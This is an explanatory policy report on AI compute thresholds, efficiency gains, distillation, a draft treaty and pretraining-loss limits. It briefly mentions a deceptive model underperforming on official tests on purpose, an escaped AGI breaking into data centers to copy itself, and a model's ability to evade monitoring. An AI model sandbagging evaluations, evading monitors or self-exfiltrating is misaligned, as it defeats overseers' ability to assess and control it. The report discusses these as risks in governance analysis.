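The United States set an early compute threshold in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump has since revoked the order. A newer order sets up a voluntary scheme with no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

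The binding thresholds are now in European and state law:

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
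| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Starts in 2027 | Similar to New York's, plus yearly outside audits of large companies from 2028 |

The European Commission can now inspect AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October. In July, the law firm Crowell & Moring still gave the Act's compute threshold as 10²⁵.

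European law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. Heim and Koessler note that the compute figure is still the most concrete test in the law.

The state laws have no such route for models below the threshold, and they put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Only these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act, as posted on the New York State Senate's website, also applies its civil penalties for unreported incidents only to these companies, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. A small developer that crossed 10²⁶ FLOP would have to report incidents in New York, but it would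 not face those penalties if it failed to.

California's legislature left small developers out of SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

New York opened an online portal for registering large developers in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources AI companies use.

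### How long an ability stays above the line

If an ability takes C FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C ÷ g^t

A training compute requirement that starts at C FLOP and falls by a factor of g each year drops below a threshold of T FLOP after ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln g years. The table sets g to three of the yearly rates discussed earlier: Patel and Han's 1.9, a middle value of 3, and the Epoch AI essay's 10.

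| Compute needed today | Threshold | g = 1.9 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ (EU) | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10²⁶ (states) | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10²⁵ (EU) | 6.1 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ (states) | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |

The compute needed to reach at least one level of ability may have fallen faster than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below even the European threshold. This drop may not be typical, since Grok 4 was probably inefficient, but Kimi K2.5 would be below the state threshold even with ten times as much compute.

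Cheaper chips have the opposite effect because they help small developers reach the thresholds. Ten million dollars buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, a little under half the European threshold of 10²⁵. If chips keep improving by 49 percent a year and rents fall to match, the same money will buy 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years and 10²⁶ in about eight. A small developer will therefore become subject to a threshold only if its chips improve enough before better methods make the extra compute unnecessary.

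The next table shows when a small developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and how much compute the training run would use by then.

| Budget | Yearly gain from methods | Wait | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.9 times | 3.0 years | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $10 million | 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $10 million | 10 times | 1.1 years | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
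| $1 million | 1.9 times | 5.2 years | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $1 million | 3 times | 3.6 years | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $1 million | 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

All six runs would be far below the state threshold. The European threshold would clearly cover only the richest small developer, and only if methods improved slowly. Faster improvement would give small developers the ability sooner, with training runs further below the thresholds.

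### Too many models above the line

In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. By April 2025, two publicly available models exceeded that level and about 30 exceeded 10²⁵, according to Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. For the end of 2028, they forecast a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ (90 percent interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10²⁵ (103 to 306).

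To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 30 to 40 percent of it on training models for release, and they divided that share among runs of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had between 2017 and 2023. In those years, runs ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of sizes contained about the same number of models. When the largest runs grow tenfold, they add another range above any fixed threshold, and more models cross it each year.

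A threshold that moves with the largest training run avoids this growth. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

The forecast has errors in both directions. It misses many smaller models because its database includes only notable ones. It also counts models that nobody offers in Europe, which European law doesn't cover, and some large models that generate only images or video.

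Covering too many models wastes a regulator's effort. By 2028, a regulator with a fixed compute threshold could be reading reports on dozens of models that are several years behind the best. Those reports would be useful if the older models' abilities were still dangerous, but a regulator with few staff might have too little time left for the newest models.

### Should the line move up or down?

Heim and Koessler describe the choice as a dilemma. To keep covering models with the same abilities, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as fast as methods improve. A threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach about 4 × 10²³ after five years. A training run of that size costs about $900,000 today and would cost about $120,000 by then, if chips kept improving and rental prices fell accordingly. The law would then apply to many academic groups and start-ups, and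 the regulator would have to find and check them all.

Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated companies manageable but leaves models with older abilities uncovered. Heim and Koessler think that might be reasonable if research shows that models just above the current threshold are fairly harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them. The speed of algorithmic progress is therefore only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall.

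The laws lean towards raising their thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to keep them focused on models "at the frontier". The EU Act defines high-impact abilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard. If they are right, a model that a small developer trained in 2029 would not meet the definition if it was only as good as the best models of 2026, however dangerous it was.

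Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must update the compute threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler suspect that including hardware rests on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more people afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

With a moving threshold, a developer also might not know whether the law will apply to its next model, because the size of the largest run is usually secret. California's review must consider whether developers can work this out before they start training, which favours a fixed number.

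### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites her argument and lists several ways a developer can make a model more capable without exceeding a compute threshold.

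Post-training is one way that efficiency gains weaken compute thresholds. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The European and state laws count the compute used in these later stages, but it adds little to the total even when the gain is large.

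Distillation also weakens compute thresholds. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, well below the European threshold, and nearly all of that went into Alibaba's pretraining. New York's first version of the RAISE Act addressed distillation directly by also covering smaller models with abilities similar to a frontier model's if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The replacement text has no such clause, and even the original would not have covered a distillation run as cheap as DeepSeek's.

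Users can also apply more computation when they run a model, which leaves its training compute unchanged. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and a program can recognise a correct answer, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed about 63 percent of the time. Large companies can do this on a much bigger scale than small developers, but a patient attacker may need only one success.

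Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect. They argue that a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and that tests of those models should then determine what safety measures they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position. Other laws already use thresholds this way. The EU, for example, imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in Europe, without assuming that they are all harmful.

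They also think the alternatives are worse as a first step. Developers can test a model's abilities only during or after training, and a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A company could design its model to do badly on the official tests, or a deceptive model might do badly on purpose. Effective compute would account for better methods, but researchers disagree about how to measure it, and outsiders would need the company's private data to check the result.

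This defence is convincing for models above the threshold. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money, and a closer look can correct the mistake. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never get a closer look. Efficiency gains make that error more common, and better testing of models above the threshold does not fix it.

Heim and Koessler's 2024 case for counting only pretraining compute is weaker now. They argued that later stages used very little compute, and they expected pretraining to remain critical. But post-training probably accounts for much of GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-4, since the two models have almost the same pretraining loss.

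Compute thresholds also work poorly for biology, where specialised models need little compute and, as Heim and Koessler report, data quality matters much more. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a thirtieth of even the special threshold for biological models in the 2023 order. A threshold low enough to cover it would apply to any laboratory with a few thousand dollars to spend on compute.

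Based on their experiments with small models, Sanderson and colleagues argue that limits on hardware can slow progress but can't stop it, because some methods save compute in runs of any size. They argue that governments should therefore pay attention to research on algorithms as well as hardware.

### What a threshold can still catch

If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, a compute threshold will cover those models for as long as they take the most compute to train. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably 10 to 100 times above the state threshold and 100 to 1,000 times above the European one. A company slightly above the state threshold could easily avoid it, because the scaling law in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* implies that cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises avoidable loss by only 1.5 percent. Cutting a run from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises it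 by about 43 percent, so a leading company would have to give up much of its advantage to avoid the threshold. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

If a fixed ability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on, a threshold gives governments a warning when a large company reaches that ability. Their time to prepare is the time a smaller developer takes to catch up, minus the time the company takes to find and report the ability. Under SB 53, large companies normally send California a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, so an ability that appeared just after one summary might go unreported for three months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber tests, which would leave one to four months to prepare. A small developer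 that trains its own model takes longer to catch up, perhaps five years if it has a thousandth of the leader's budget and the cost of matching today's best model falls fourfold a year.

Once that time runs out, the threshold can't identify which small developers have the ability. It would give no warning if a small group discovered the kind of learning method Byrnes expects. His guess of ten H100s for two weeks is about a three-thousandth of the European threshold. Heim and Koessler recognise that a new approach to learning could break the link between compute and ability, but they expect any such change to be gradual. If it were sudden, no large company would have built a similar system first, and governments would have no earlier report to learn from.

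## What could governments do if little compute were enough?

Governments can't use today's compute thresholds to identify which small developers have a dangerous ability. They could set much lower thresholds, restrict research, limit something other than compute, or strengthen their defences on the assumption that AGI will spread. How well each option works depends on how AGI comes to need so little compute, and there are three outcomes to plan for.

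If large companies stay years ahead as costs fall for everyone, small developers can build AGI only after a large company has done so, which gives governments time to prepare.

If developers converge, small ones come so close to the frontier that the gap hardly matters for most uses. Gundlach and colleagues expect this for any ability with an upper limit. Governments would then get less warning, and rules for the largest companies would miss many systems that are nearly as good as theirs.

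If a breakthrough suddenly makes AGI cheap, as Byrnes expects, a small group could train it for a few thousand dollars before any large company has built something similar, and hardly anyone would have time to prepare.

### Lower compute caps

MIRI has drafted an unusually strict plan for limiting compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

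| Activity | Approximate cost today | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Up to $22,000 | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | $22,000 to $2.2 million | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Over $2.2 million | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Over $220,000 | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Over $500,000 to buy in 2025 | Only in monitored facilities |

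DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. A small developer could spend $10,000 on a training run without approval and $1 million with it, but a $10 million run would be illegal. To get approval, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before the run started.

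The limit on clusters should make illegal training too slow to be practical. At a quarter of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Few individuals own that many, but a university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit.

To enforce these rules, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also need regular physical access, because nobody can yet reliably check from a distance what a chip is doing. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence.

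The treaty has to cover the whole world to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The 1922 naval treaty, for example, made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of warships. But Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

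Better training methods would also weaken the limit on clusters. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored must shrink threefold a year to give the same protection. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would be below two H100s after two years and below a single RTX 4090 gaming card after five. A month after the draft treaty, Scher forecast in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the compute needed would fall twentyfold over the following year. At that rate, the limit would drop below one gaming card within two years, although part of the fall comes from distilling stronger models, which the treaty would prevent people from building. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

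### If a gaming card is enough

The treaty's effect on small developers depends on how much compute AGI takes. The next table applies the treaty's limits to several estimates from earlier sections.

| Compute needed to train AGI | Basis | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Byrnes's guess of ten H100s for two weeks | 9 days | Allowed without notice |
| 10²³ FLOP | A lifetime of learning at Byrnes's estimate of the brain's speed | 10 months | Needs approval |
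| 10²⁴ FLOP | A lifetime of learning at Carlsmith's central figure | 8 years | At the limit |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Low estimate for the largest runs of late 2026 | 8,000 years | Banned |

If Byrnes's guess is right, a group could train AGI without breaking any of the treaty's compute rules. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where the giant data centers are and what code they run.

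That is a fair criticism of compute controls as a way to stop the final training run, but they could still slow the search for the method. Barnett's trend suggests that a typical innovation in 2028 will need about a thousand H100s to test, so a limit of 16 unmonitored chips would be a serious obstacle if the new method were as hard to test. The limit would matter much less if researchers can make most of the progress with toy models, as Byrnes expects.

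Chips also limit how many copies of an AGI can run. If each copy needs one RTX 4090, as Byrnes estimates, 16 H100s could run roughly 50 to 190 copies at human speed, depending on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck. Colossus 2 could run between 5 million and 18 million. A hundred copies working as tireless experts could do a lot of harm, but they would have far less power than millions. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of AGIs by the time anyone builds one, so an escaped system would have good reason to break into data centers to run more copies of itself. A government that knew where the data centers were could guard them better and cut their power in an emergency, so this knowledge may be more useful for containing an AGI than Byrnes suggests.

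### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but don't think limits on compute can last without them. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady fall in compute requirements. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. A similar jump could come with little warning. A method outside deep learning might need so little compute that the treaty would fail.

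The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify, but allow safe, specialised work, such as research on self-driving cars. Governments would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the work at companies like Anthropic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

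The best-known precedent is from nuclear physics. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their work on fission, in case Germany used it to make a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, and in 1946 Congress made the design of nuclear weapons secret by law.

Secrecy about nuclear weapons delayed other countries but did not stop them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. To build it, they would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to make. Chips are a similar obstacle to building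 today's AI. If AGI needed only a gaming graphics card, governments would have to rely on secrecy alone.

Byrnes doubts that governments would try to regulate the research that worries him most, in which people experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online. He calls regulating it "a hell of an ask". He also says that most campaigns against AI focus on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present their work as the safer alternative. Byrnes thinks most of these researchers believe this and will convince regulators too.

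A milder rule would let people do research on efficiency but not publish it. Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret, so the rule would mainly affect universities and companies like DeepSeek. It could make small developers take longer to catch up with the frontier, but it would also make it harder for outside safety researchers to understand new systems. It probably wouldn't prevent a sudden breakthrough, because a censor would have to recognise the crucial idea when it still looked like just another experiment with a toy model.

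### Limits on pretraining loss

More efficient algorithms would not weaken a limit on what a model can do. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to set such a limit. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

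Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

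A loss limit applies equally to two models with the same loss, even if one took 10²⁸ FLOP to train and the other 10²⁶. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he wants to work with other companies on shared measures but sees three problems with using loss alone. One is that loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining. In his example, given in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3 because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, even though it scores 137 on an index of ability and o3 scores 149.

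Companies could also make a model's loss worse without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity, the measure of loss that OpenAI uses, would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that ordinary text contains.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more trial-and-error learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

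A loss limit would slow progress but not stop it. If frontier models follow the trend Ivanov found in open-weight ones, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He thinks that would still be better than nothing, but he isn't sure the trend would hold if companies put all their effort into other kinds of training.

A limit on model ability that applied only to large companies could also help small developers catch up. Lorica mentions Anthropic's concern that companies could use the pause to find better ways to train models. If those methods leaked, everyone could reach the permitted level of ability more cheaply. Even without leaks, small developers would gradually close the gap and eventually reach the limit. The pause would give governments time to prepare, but they would have to extend the limit to small developers by the time those developers reached it.

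Governments would have trouble enforcing a rule based on a model's loss, because they can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about. A system that learned like a brain might not predict text, so it would have no comparable loss. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Testers could apply these measures to an AGI built by a new method, but only once it existed.

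### Rules for companies

Governments could also attach duties to a company instead of to each model. State laws in California and New York do this in part by placing most duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A limit based on spending would cover more companies. If it applied to anyone who spent more than $100 million a year on research computing, it would cover Z.ai and MiniMax but no small actors. A company that trained more efficiently would still be covered unless it also cut its total spending.

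Such rules can cover what a company does between releases. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports two voluntary steps by Anthropic. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

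A law could require steps like these. Security is especially important against small actors, because they could run a stolen AGI without training anything. A duty to protect training methods would also make it harder for small actors to reproduce an AGI.

Company rules work best if frontier developers stay ahead, because the rules then cover whoever reaches each new ability first. If other developers catch up, a growing number of capable systems will come from groups outside the rules. The rules would almost certainly miss a group that made a sudden breakthrough, because it might have no revenue and nobody would notice a few thousand dollars of spending.

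### Controls on distillation

Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to follow a stronger developer, and it has become a subject of dispute between governments. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026), three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in September 2026. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

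An unnamed American official said that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves supports the second view.

A company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they buy and hiding the model's reasoning. It might notice a customer collecting 4 billion tokens, roughly what it takes to distil R1, although the customer could spread the requests over many accounts. It is much less likely to notice someone collecting 1,000 worked solutions, the number that s1 was trained on. These measures are useless for an open-weight model, because people can generate as much text as they like on their own computers.

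The draft treaty would not catch low-compute distillation either. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model on R1's answers took less than a tenth of the compute at which monitoring would start.

Even partial controls can give defenders more time if frontier developers keep their lead. They could also delay smaller developers in catching up, but they would not affect a new method that learned from scratch.

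### Defences that work whoever builds the system

Some defences don't require governments to know who has a dangerous model. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. Someone who learned from an AI how to make a virus would still have to get past these checks. But attackers will look for companies that don't screen orders, so governments would have to make screening compulsory and get other countries to do the same.

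Governments could also speed up software repairs, the slow part of Project Glasswing. They could pay volunteer maintainers to write and test repairs, and require hospitals and power companies to install them quickly.

Scher and colleagues support defences like these but don't think they are enough. Some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against, and they suggest biological weapons as an example. A superintelligent system might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of.

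If frontier developers keep their lead, defenders have the most time to finish this work. After a sudden breakthrough, defenders would have to rely mostly on what they had already built. DNA screening and patched software would still stop some human attackers who used the new system, but they might not stop a superintelligent AI that was looking for a way around them.
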